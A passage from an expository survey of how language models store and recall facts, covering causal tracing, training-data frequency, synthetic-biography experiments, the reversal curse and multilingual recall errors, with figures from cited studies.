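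One reason is that edits worked almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to a paraphrase. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the layer held the original fact. The finding about the subject's last token is better supported, because edits aimed at that token also work better on average than edits aimed at other tokens.

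### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They chose a very simple set of facts, namely which of three sports an athlete plays, and studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls them. They could describe the start and end of the process. Early attention layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name at the position of its last token, and a few layers later a simple linear calculation can extract the sport from the vector there.

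Five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons lie between these two points, and the researchers couldn't break down what happens in them into steps that made sense to a person. Their best guess was that there may be little more to find, since nothing about the name Michael Jordan implies basketball. A network that has to memorise arbitrary pairs has no rule to follow, so its calculation may not divide into meaningful parts.

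### Four contributions to one answer

The later stages turned out to be easier to analyse. Chughtai and colleagues calculated how much each attention head at the last position raised the score of each token. They also divided a head's contribution between the subject and the relation, according to where its information came from. In Pythia 2.8B they found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads get their information from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy or Rome, whatever the prompt asks.
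- Relation heads get theirs from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

The effects of these components add up, so none has to identify the answer alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of Italy, Spain and all other countries. Italy ends up with 4 and the others with 2, so Italy is about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as each of them.

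This changes the three-step account, in which the relation helped attention select the right attribute from the subject's vector. In Pythia, some heads extract attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball", which ends up below the correct country only because the relation heads and MLPs add nothing to its score.

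The sum also suggests how a model could produce a plausible wrong answer. If the subject heads contributed nothing useful, perhaps because the subject is obscure, the relation heads and MLPs would still favour countries, and the model would probably name one. The invented birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern, since each was a proper date. But Chughtai and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They used a small handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Other internal features, which respond to familiar names, may also affect whether a model attempts an answer.

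### Llama, Qwen and the skipped layers

Models newer than GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia don't all recall facts the same way. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models, using 100 sentences for each. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs again had the largest effect at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

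An early attention layer could matter because its weights contain facts, or because it combines the parts of a name for the MLPs to use. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which have no parts to combine. The Qwen pattern remained, which makes the second explanation less likely.

Choe and colleagues' other tests gave conflicting results. Setting attention outputs to zero in five consecutive early layers removed many subject-related tokens from what most Qwen models produced, as we would expect if those layers matter. But in another test, they restored the subject's vector while keeping one sublayer in its noisy state. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the benefit of restoration by 8% when the sublayer was the attention layer with the most concentrated effect, and by 84% when it was the corresponding MLP layer. They think this test underestimates attention's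 role, because information can travel around a blocked attention layer by other routes, and they conclude that early attention contributes more than MLPs to recall in Qwen. The results seem to me to support a weaker claim, that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT models while the MLPs remain important in both.

The cause of the difference is unknown. MLP size, the number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not explain it. One Llama model with 3 billion weights also relied on early attention in the zeroing test, so the difference isn't strictly between model families.

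Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to build the subject's vector. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" and still get the answer "German". On average this was about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

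Then they tried leaving out layers before that point. They passed Merkel's vectors from one layer to a later one, and filled the skipped layers with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They could tell whether the model needed the skipped layers by whether its answer changed from "German" to "English". In their illustration of the method, jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 gives "English", whereas jumping to layer 4 keeps "German".

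Hochman and colleagues removed as many layers as they could and were left with a path that averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as one step, so no single layer supplies the fact. The path skipped at least one layer for 33% of prompts in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen. When they allowed paths to end later in the network, they found a second working path for more than 80% of prompts in both models. These second paths were longer and ended much deeper, on average around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen.

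This redundancy may help explain the editing results. If a fact takes several steps to build, an edit can succeed by changing any step the model needs, wherever the original information came from. But the alternative paths appeared only when the researchers intervened, and it is unclear whether a model uses them when it runs normally. Hochman and colleagues mention that the paths could be leftovers from training.

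The word order also differs from that of the Colosseum prompt. In most of the study's prompts the relation comes before the subject, so the vectors for "Angela Merkel" can already encode that the question is about a language, and the network doesn't have to prepare for every possible question. In the few prompts where the subject came first, LLaMA's paths ended in later layers but Qwen's did not, and the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

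### Facts in the vectors themselves

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) challenge the lookup table most directly in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They point out that theories of associative memory usually give each subject a random vector, which contains no information about the subject, so the MLP or attention weights must store all the facts. Real models learn their initial vectors during training, so a model could store the facts in those vectors and use the MLP only to select the one needed to answer the question. The vector for the Colosseum would contain a code for its country, another for its city and so on, and the same small MLP could pick out the country for any building.

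In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. The models could memorise all the facts with 128 numbers per vector when they were able to learn the subjects' vectors, but needed 512 to learn all 16 relations when those vectors were random and fixed.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested what the MLP had learned by freezing it and inventing a new set of facts. They calculated new subject vectors that encoded these facts in the same format as before. Without further training, the MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had stored the old facts should have been useless for the new ones, so this one had learned a general method of selection.

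They also made the vectors too short to hold all the facts. In 78 to 84% of the resulting errors, the model gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, like answering "Rome" when asked for the Colosseum's country. By chance, this would happen 0.37% of the time. When a model with 48 numbers per vector got a question wrong, the right answer still had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096. As with overlapping keys, the memory returns a mixture in which a wrong answer scores highest.

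It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five pretrained models with up to 14 billion weights, by training linear calculations to predict attributes from the subject's vector. They also tested three of the models on Wikipedia facts that the model knew. At the best layer, the calculation ranked the first token of the right attribute above the entire vocabulary for 53 to 55% of these facts, compared with 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. This shows only that the information is present, since nobody has run the swap experiment on these models.

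The signal was also weaker in the initial vectors than in the middle of the network. That makes sense, because most names have several tokens and there is no initial vector for "Angela Merkel" as a whole. The model has to build one, and early MLPs and attention could do so by looking up information about her. Later layers would then only need to select the language. If so, the new theory describes the selection in a large model, and the early layers may still work much like a lookup table.

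### What remains of the three steps

A looser version of the first step still holds. In all the model families that researchers have traced, information about the subject builds up at the last token of its name, and the answer depends on that information. When Hochman and colleagues built Merkel-type vectors along the shortest path and then replaced them with another subject's, LLaMA and Qwen lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. Early MLPs add much of the subject information, but attention also contributes, by an amount that varies between models. We can no longer assume that a fact is stored in one place, or that the layer where an edit works is the layer that stored the original fact.

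In the other two steps, the last position combines the subject with the relation, and attention carries the attribute there, but the model doesn't always extract the attribute in a single late step from a finished vector. For about half of the prompts in Hochman and colleagues' experiments, the vector at the end of the path was not enough, and the model also needed earlier versions of it. In Pythia, the relation adds its own support to a whole class of answers.

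Nearly all of this evidence comes from short prompts that a model completes correctly with a single word, and from models with at most 14 billion weights. Ravfogel and colleagues did classify errors, but in a one-layer network and with invented facts. We have much less direct evidence about what happens inside a large model when it fails to recall a fact it has stored.

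## How often, and in how many forms, a fact appears in training

Researchers can also study recall by counting how often a fact appears in the training text and comparing the counts with the model's answers. This is hard because "frequency" can mean at least four different things. The question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is Florence, can illustrate them.

- Mentions of the fact are passages that say Dante was born in Florence. Nobody can search for every possible wording, so researchers usually count the documents that name both Dante and Florence.
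- Mentions of the subject are all passages about Dante, including those about his poems that never name Florence.
- Popularity is public interest in Dante, usually measured by views of his Wikipedia page.
- The general probability of the answer is how often Florence is the right answer to questions about a poet's birthplace, whoever the poet is.

Dante's country is easier to guess than his city, even though the subject mentions and page views are the same for both questions. More poets come from Italy than from Florence, and the name Alighieri sounds Italian. Nobody knows his exact date of birth, so no document can state it, however famous he is. A singer who became famous last month may have millions of page views but hardly any mentions in text that developers collected a year ago.

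### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents that name both a question's subject and its answer. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of the GPT-Neo and BLOOM model families, with a program that identifies people, places and other entities. To check the method, they read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

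Accuracy rose steadily with the number of matching documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase.

Confusing questions are unlikely to be why models do worse on rare facts. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and so did models that had the right paragraph in their prompt. But we can learn little from this about how hard the answers are to remember, because both the people and the models could read them in the text.

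Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large web collection, then deleted every matching document for a sample of TriviaQA questions and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. For questions with few, both models did poorly and the deletion made little difference.

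The deletion removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Deleting the same amount of unrelated text would have been a useful control. The experiment still gives good evidence that the model needed those documents, but it doesn't show which of their properties mattered, because deleting them removed repetitions, different wordings and related facts together.

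Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead measured a subject's popularity by page views, which are much easier to collect. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%. The gains from larger models were mainly on popular subjects.

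For some relations, a subject's popularity hardly affected accuracy. Models named the right country about as often for obscure subjects as for famous ones, probably because they could guess it from the subject's name. For questions about colours, they often gave a common answer, such as red. On questions about directors, where guessing is harder, accuracy rose clearly with popularity.

### How later work changed the picture

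Page views turned out to be a stand-in for a more direct measure, the number of passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on Wikipedia after labelling the entities in each passage, including those that appear only as "he" or "the team". On PopQA, the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views or counts of the subject or the answer alone. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either one no longer predicted accuracy.

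The trend between size and accuracy in one early model family seems to have been a poor guide to later models. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend for questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ weights, over five million times as many as its largest version has, to match people who could read the relevant text. No model is anywhere near that size, yet the best score on SimpleQA Verified, which asks about obscure details, is now 94%. The two sets of questions differ, so this score doesn't directly refute the estimate.

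The early studies also treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model had not learned the fact. But in the strongest models tested on WikiProfile, most of the accuracy gap between popular and obscure facts came from failures to recall facts the models had stored. Models can learn something about an entity from even a single mention. Ye and colleagues tested two OLMo 2 models on entities mentioned once, using multiple-choice questions where chance was 25%. The model with 7 billion weights scored 54%, and the one with 32 billion scored 68%. On frequent entities, they scored 87% and 92%. But the researchers searched only for exact names, so a few of the entities counted as having one mention may also have appeared under other spellings.

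### From common answers to individual facts

It is hard to watch a model learn a particular fact from real training text, so Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented people, each with a unique name and six random attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They generated biographies from sentence templates and trained a small transformer on them, with 44 million weights, not counting its token vectors. They tested it on new wordings, so it could not succeed by repeating a sentence from training.

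They compared the model with an ideal predictor that knows how common each attribute is but nothing about any individual. Such a predictor's average penalty is the entropy of the attribute,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people with value $a$. If 200 birthplaces are equally common, $H = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$. A model with a lower penalty than this must know something about individuals.

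The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned which values were common and reached the penalty of the ideal predictor. Then it stopped improving for a long time, and the length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, it began to connect people's names with their attributes.

To recall a birthplace, the model has to move information from the person's name to the position where it predicts the answer. Early in training, attention at that position went mostly to the words that describe the attribute, such as "is a native of". Little of the error signal therefore reached the name, so training adjusted the wrong parts of the calculation. Attention to the name grew during the plateau.

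Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model from scratch with attention patterns taken from another model. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, as we would expect if attention to the attribute words interferes with learning.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others. The researchers made the person at rank $k$ appear with a probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ everyone appears equally often, and at $\alpha = 0.7$ the tenth person appears a fifth as often as the first. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau. The few people who appear often give the model enough repetition to learn which tokens to attend to, and it can then use the same attention patterns for everyone else.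 But it learns slowly about the people who rarely appear. Training on a small group first and the whole population afterwards gave better results than keeping the same mix throughout.

The same training also produced confident errors, or confabulations, even though the text contained no false statements. When the model was given a biography of someone absent from its training data, the best prediction it could make was to assign each value a probability matching how common that value was. It did roughly this at first. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to favour particular wrong values for unfamiliar people, though less confidently than it predicted the attributes of people in its training data.

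When the model was later trained on new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. Attention patterns stayed stable during this loss, and a network with only an MLP showed the same behaviour, so the researchers attribute the loss to changes in the MLPs.

Real models also learn many common facts early. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested versions of OLMo-7B saved during training on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly rose over the following 1.5 trillion. The link between a fact's frequency and how likely the model was to recall it was weak after 41 billion tokens and strong after about 125 billion. In the final version,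 the probability of recall had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of frequency.

This correlation describes the overall trend and is less informative about individual facts. Liu and colleagues also used a simple cutoff, predicting that the model would recall an English fact if at least 108 documents contained both its subject and its answer. The rule was right for 82% of the facts, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. In other languages, the model recalled some facts that were rare in that language but common in English, which a count within one language would miss.

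The type of answer also affects when a model learns a fact. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-7B first reached 80% accuracy after 104 billion tokens when the answer was a place or something similar, such as a sport, and after 293 billion when it was a person's name. The researchers suggest names take longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose from.

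### A thousand repetitions of one wording

Zucchet and colleagues varied the wording of their biographies because *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) had shown what happens without variation. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and wrote one six-sentence biography for each, always in the same order: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton and worked at Meta Platforms.

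After training on the biographies, the model could reproduce them almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and asked it about the other half, and it answered 9.7% of the questions about the second group correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model that had gone through the biographies 1,350 times did no better. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, these models had encoded the facts but didn't know them.

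Changing the form of the text changed the result:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random sentence order | 96.6% |

Probes of the model's internal vectors suggest why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed just after Anya's name could hardly predict her employer. Only a probe at the word before "Meta Platforms" could, and by then the text had given her birth date, birthplace, university and subject. The model had in effect learned that a person with all of these details works at Meta. In the key-value picture, the whole preceding text was the key, and a question that contains only Anya's name doesn't match it. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict all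 six attributes directly after the name.

More variety can sometimes lower accuracy. Putting the six sentences in a single random order for each person reduced it to 4.4%, because each person's sentences still appeared in only one order and the birth date no longer reliably followed the name. Replacing "she" with the full name helped. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Wikipedia text. Among frequent facts, those their model got right came slightly more often from passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Different sentences seem to help most when each gives the model a usable link from the name to the fact.

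Adding questions to the training data can have the same effect as rewording. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on one biography per person mixed with questions about half of the people, its accuracy on questions about the other half rose to 86.6%. However, their mixture was very unlike ordinary training text because it contained four questions for every biography.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared two-stage and mixed training in models that were already pretrained. It used biographies of 10,000 invented people, with questions about 5,000 of them for training and questions about the rest for testing. In two-stage training, the model studied all the biographies first and then the questions. In mixed training, it got both in random order. In the scores given in a short 2026 version of the study, Llama-3.2 3B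 answered 35.9% of the test questions correctly after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training, while Pythia answered 10.5% and 48.9%. Llama reproduced at least 97% of the biographical facts under both schedules, so it had not forgotten them.

After two-stage training, Llama's accuracy fell as the biography went on, from 78.9% for the birth date, which came first, to 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth. It then rose to 31.3% for blood type, which came last, perhaps because there are only a few blood types to choose from.

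Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of failed recall in the vectors that the model forms just before it retrieves an answer. After mixed training, a question about a person usually produced a vector similar to the one from the matching sentence in the biography, but after two-stage training it usually didn't. For one attribute, 76% of the pairs passed the researchers' threshold for similarity after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. Questions and biographies also pushed the vectors in similar directions throughout mixed training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recall fails because the question and the biography produce different vectors. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the two training schedules may have changed other things too, and the researchers did not test whether correcting the vectors alone would restore recall.

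Variety helps less with real documents, which contain more than lists of attributes. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that postdate OLMo 2's training. They trained each model on the same number of tokens about each document, but in different forms. One model was trained on repeated copies of the original, another on the original and nine paraphrases, and others on explanations of it in the style of a blog, a textbook and a question-and-answer site.

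In a version of the experiment close to ordinary pretraining, a model with 7 billion weights scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts before training on the texts. Repeating the original text raised the score to 37.2%, adding paraphrases raised it to 37.5%, and adding explanations as well raised it to 40.3%. Explanations alone gave the best score on this test of recognition, 42.3%, even though they contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did. But a model trained only on explanations was worse at recall, tested by completing statements with the exact missing words. Paraphrases helped only when training used small batches of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about them.

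### What frequent facts have in common

A fact that appears in 10,000 web documents has probably appeared in many wordings and next to many related facts. It may also be easy to guess. Any of these could account for part of the rise in Kandpal and colleagues' curves. We can rarely change one of them in natural text without changing the others.

Invented biographies are the best way to control for guessing. Zucchet and colleagues drew each attribute at random, so the model could not infer a birthplace from a name, and their baseline measures exactly how well it could do by giving common answers. With real facts, a model may be able to infer the answer from such clues. Ye and colleagues also asked about events after OLMo 2's release, keeping only questions that all three models had failed every time without answer options. With four options, the models still chose correctly 33 to 44% of the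 time, so some of their success on entities they had seen once may also come from ruling out wrong options.

A model can also answer a question based on how often a name appears in training, without having learned the relevant fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested a small OLMo 2 model on comparisons such as which of two countries has the larger area. During its first 1,000 training steps, the model mostly picked the name that appears more often in training. Big countries get more mentions, so this can produce right answers even when the model has learned nothing about area.

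To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, an experiment must hold the amount of text fixed, as Lee and colleagues did, or show that repeating the same text more often doesn't help, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. Allen-Zhu and Li's result is more striking, but it comes from biographies with an unnaturally rigid order. Web text already varies, so a common fact probably appears in more than one wording. A fact mentioned only once has only one wording, so we can't tell the effect of low frequency from that of low variety.

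The effect of connections between facts is the hardest to isolate. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people ("celebrities") also improved a model's answers about people with only one biography. Whether a model can recall a rare fact therefore depends partly on how the rest of the training text is written. Already knowing the subject may help too. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when models continued training on documents with updated facts, how often an entity had appeared in earlier training was the strongest predictor of whether they learned anything new about it. The models learned facts about frequent entities only briefly, and hardly learned facts about rare entities at all. However, frequent entities also differ from rare ones in other ways, so this correlation may not be causal.

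Statistical adjustment costs less than retraining a model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated from existing data that co-occurrence counts influence models' answers. Such estimates depend on measuring everything else that affects the answers, and wording and connections are difficult to measure. A cleaner test would set the number of mentions and the number of wordings separately for each fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a synthetic design that would allow this, with a table specifying which facts appear in which templates. Applying it to a large model would require controlling the model's pretraining text, which few researchers outside AI companies can afford.

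## How the question and the reasoning before the answer affect recall

A cue is the part of a question or its context that starts retrieval. In "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", the cues are the actor's name and the word "mother", and the answer is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The cues in a question can differ from those in the training text in four ways: the question may ask about the fact in the opposite direction, use other words, refer to its subject indirectly, or be in another language.

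### The mother and the son

The order in which a fact's parts are given has the largest effect, at least in the laboratory. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on short sentences about invented people. In one set the name always came first (for example, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"), and in another the description came first. Each set had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. A third set gave other facts in both orders, so the models had a chance to learn that such sentences are reversible.

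After training on name-first sentences, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50% of prompts that contained a name, but it never gave the right name for a description. After training on description-first sentences, it gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 0.1% of names. To look for weaker traces of learning, the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set, and found no significant difference in 12 training runs. Larger models, more data and other training settings didn't help. Yet a model can easily reverse such a sentence when the sentence is in its prompt, so the problem lies in what training adds to the weights.

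The same researchers asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

This second result is harder to interpret. Tom Cruise is far more famous than his mother, so reversing the question also changes how common the name in it is. The researchers also kept only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. They worried that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, but base Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

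Newer models have a much smaller problem with ordinary encyclopedic facts. GPT-5's gap on WikiProfile, for example, is nine points. Many facts probably appear on the web in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare. They train on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improves answers to reverse questions.

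People also find it harder to recall things like the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as a drop to zero.

### Why one direction doesn't bring the other

The simplest explanation is that next-token prediction trains only one direction. When a model trains on the sentence about Barrington, the penalty depends only on how well it predicts the film from her name. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about the film to Barrington's vectors without adding anything about Barrington to the film's. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse facts at zero.

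Models trained to fill in blanks provide a test, because a blank can fall anywhere in a sentence. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), one such model, GLM, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) varied which words were hidden during training. On questions about invented celebrities, a BERT model trained to fill in hidden words, including names, answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, and a Gemma model trained on a similar exercise answered 45%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for. The models needed practice predicting that name, and seeing the words on both sides of a blank was not enough.

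Even the successful models seem to have stored each fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. Given the difference between two facts' vectors, a simple classifier also couldn't reliably tell whether one fact was the reverse of the other. These results rule out only a simple linear link between a fact and its reverse, so a more complicated one may exist.

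Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found a case in which an ordinary transformer learns to reverse facts. They represented each person with a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. The model saw facts about many people in both directions, and each fact about the others in only one direction. It then ranked the right answer near the top for the missing directions. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, was 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that the right answer always came first.

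Transformers fail at this when the people have ordinary names. Wang and Sun suspect that a model represents a person one way when it reads the name and another way when it is about to produce it, and does not connect the two. Similar names add another difficulty, because an update about one person also changes the representation of the other. If they are right, the training objective is only part of the cause. Training gives the model no direct practice with the reverse question, and the separate representations keep practice in one direction from helping with the other.

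### Four names to choose from

Models that cannot produce the answer to a reversed question can often recognise it, which Calderon and colleagues took as a sign that the association exists in both directions. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented celebrities, controlling the order of the training sentences. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Open-question scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the response. On the multiple-choice questions, guessing among the four options would give 25%.

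| Training sentences | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | description | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | name | 4.9 | 28.1 |

After name-first training, the model could pick the right name for a description but could hardly ever produce that name itself, which agrees with the results on WikiProfile. After description-first training, the model could usually produce the name from the description but, surprisingly, did little better than chance when given the same description and four names to choose from.

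Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards names, in which a model starts its recall from whatever names it finds, including those among the options. After name-first training, the model can recall the description that goes with each name and see which one fits, but after description-first training it can't. When the researchers told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, another name among the options, and chose him.

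The results support the earlier doubt about the question on Bobby Paterson's band, because a model can choose correctly by working from the options in the trained direction.

### Other words and indirect references

The wording of a question usually affects recall less than the direction in which it asks for the fact. On WikiProfile, models answered questions in everyday phrasing about as well on average as questions phrased like Wikipedia, probably because varied training text gives a model several usable cues for the same fact.

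In conversation, people often mention a subject in passing and ask about it later, which further complicates recall. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) compared direct questions with two-sentence stories about 1,742 facts. In one story, someone travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, and the question is which official language to use. The researchers tested nine models, with 1 to 12 billion weights each, in five languages.

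Accuracy generally fell, most of all on questions about capitals, headquarters and native languages. It hardly changed on questions about continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. Stories about manufacturers even improved accuracy slightly in English and Chinese. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but size made less difference in the Qwen family. The traveller's name had no consistent effect, whether it was invented or real, English or Korean.

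The stories still name the country, so they test a mild form of indirect reference. Some of the loss may also come from the grading, which counted an answer only if the response began with it. Models may be more likely to reply in a full sentence after a story than after a plain question, although three sample answers in each prompt showed them the format.

### Ottawa becomes Toronto

A multilingual model may recall a fact correctly but get it wrong when converting it to the language of the question. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, and converted the vector at the last position into token scores after every layer. In the middle layers, the scores favoured the correct answer, "Ottawa", in English, but the model then answered "Toronto", in Chinese.

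On average across the wrong answers, the right answer also rose through the rankings in the middle layers, much as it does in successful recall, but a wrong one overtook it in the last few layers. When Wang and colleagues replaced those last layers with a simple linear calculation, Llama 2's average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often failed conversion causes errors. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly across six languages. In 21.7% of the errors, the model had the right English answer in its middle layers but failed to convert it into the question's language. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never ranked first, so most errors arose before conversion. Some of those facts may be missing from the weights.

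The model was better at translation than these failures suggest. When Lu and colleagues gave it the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56.1% of the time. They calculated the average difference between its vectors for translation prompts and for factual questions, and added that difference to its vectors while it answered factual questions. The share of correct English answers that it translated correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. They also added a second vector to strengthen the earlier recall stage, and the two together raised average accuracy by 19 points. Neither vector contained the answers to particular questions, so the gain must come largely from facts that were already in the weights.

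These results fit the three-step account of recall. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2025) reports that a model gathers information about the subject independently of the language, and that only the way it extracts the answer depends on the language.

Training can improve the conversion too. For *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen 2.5 7B for answering the same multiple-choice question correctly in 12 languages. Accuracy on open questions about other facts rose from 47.7% to 57.1% in seven of those languages, and from 35.8% to 44% in ten languages left out of training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers added only about three to four percentage points.

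### The capital of Poland is London

A prompt can also contain a cue that leads the model to a wrong answer, or to a newer one. Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, and a model with older training data should accept that result when the prompt includes it, but a model that accepts every claim in a prompt is easy to mislead.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studied conflicts between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge in 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks what the capital of Poland is. Across 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, the models gave the stored answer 30% of the time on average. They did so 58% of the time for official languages and 7% of the time for company headquarters.

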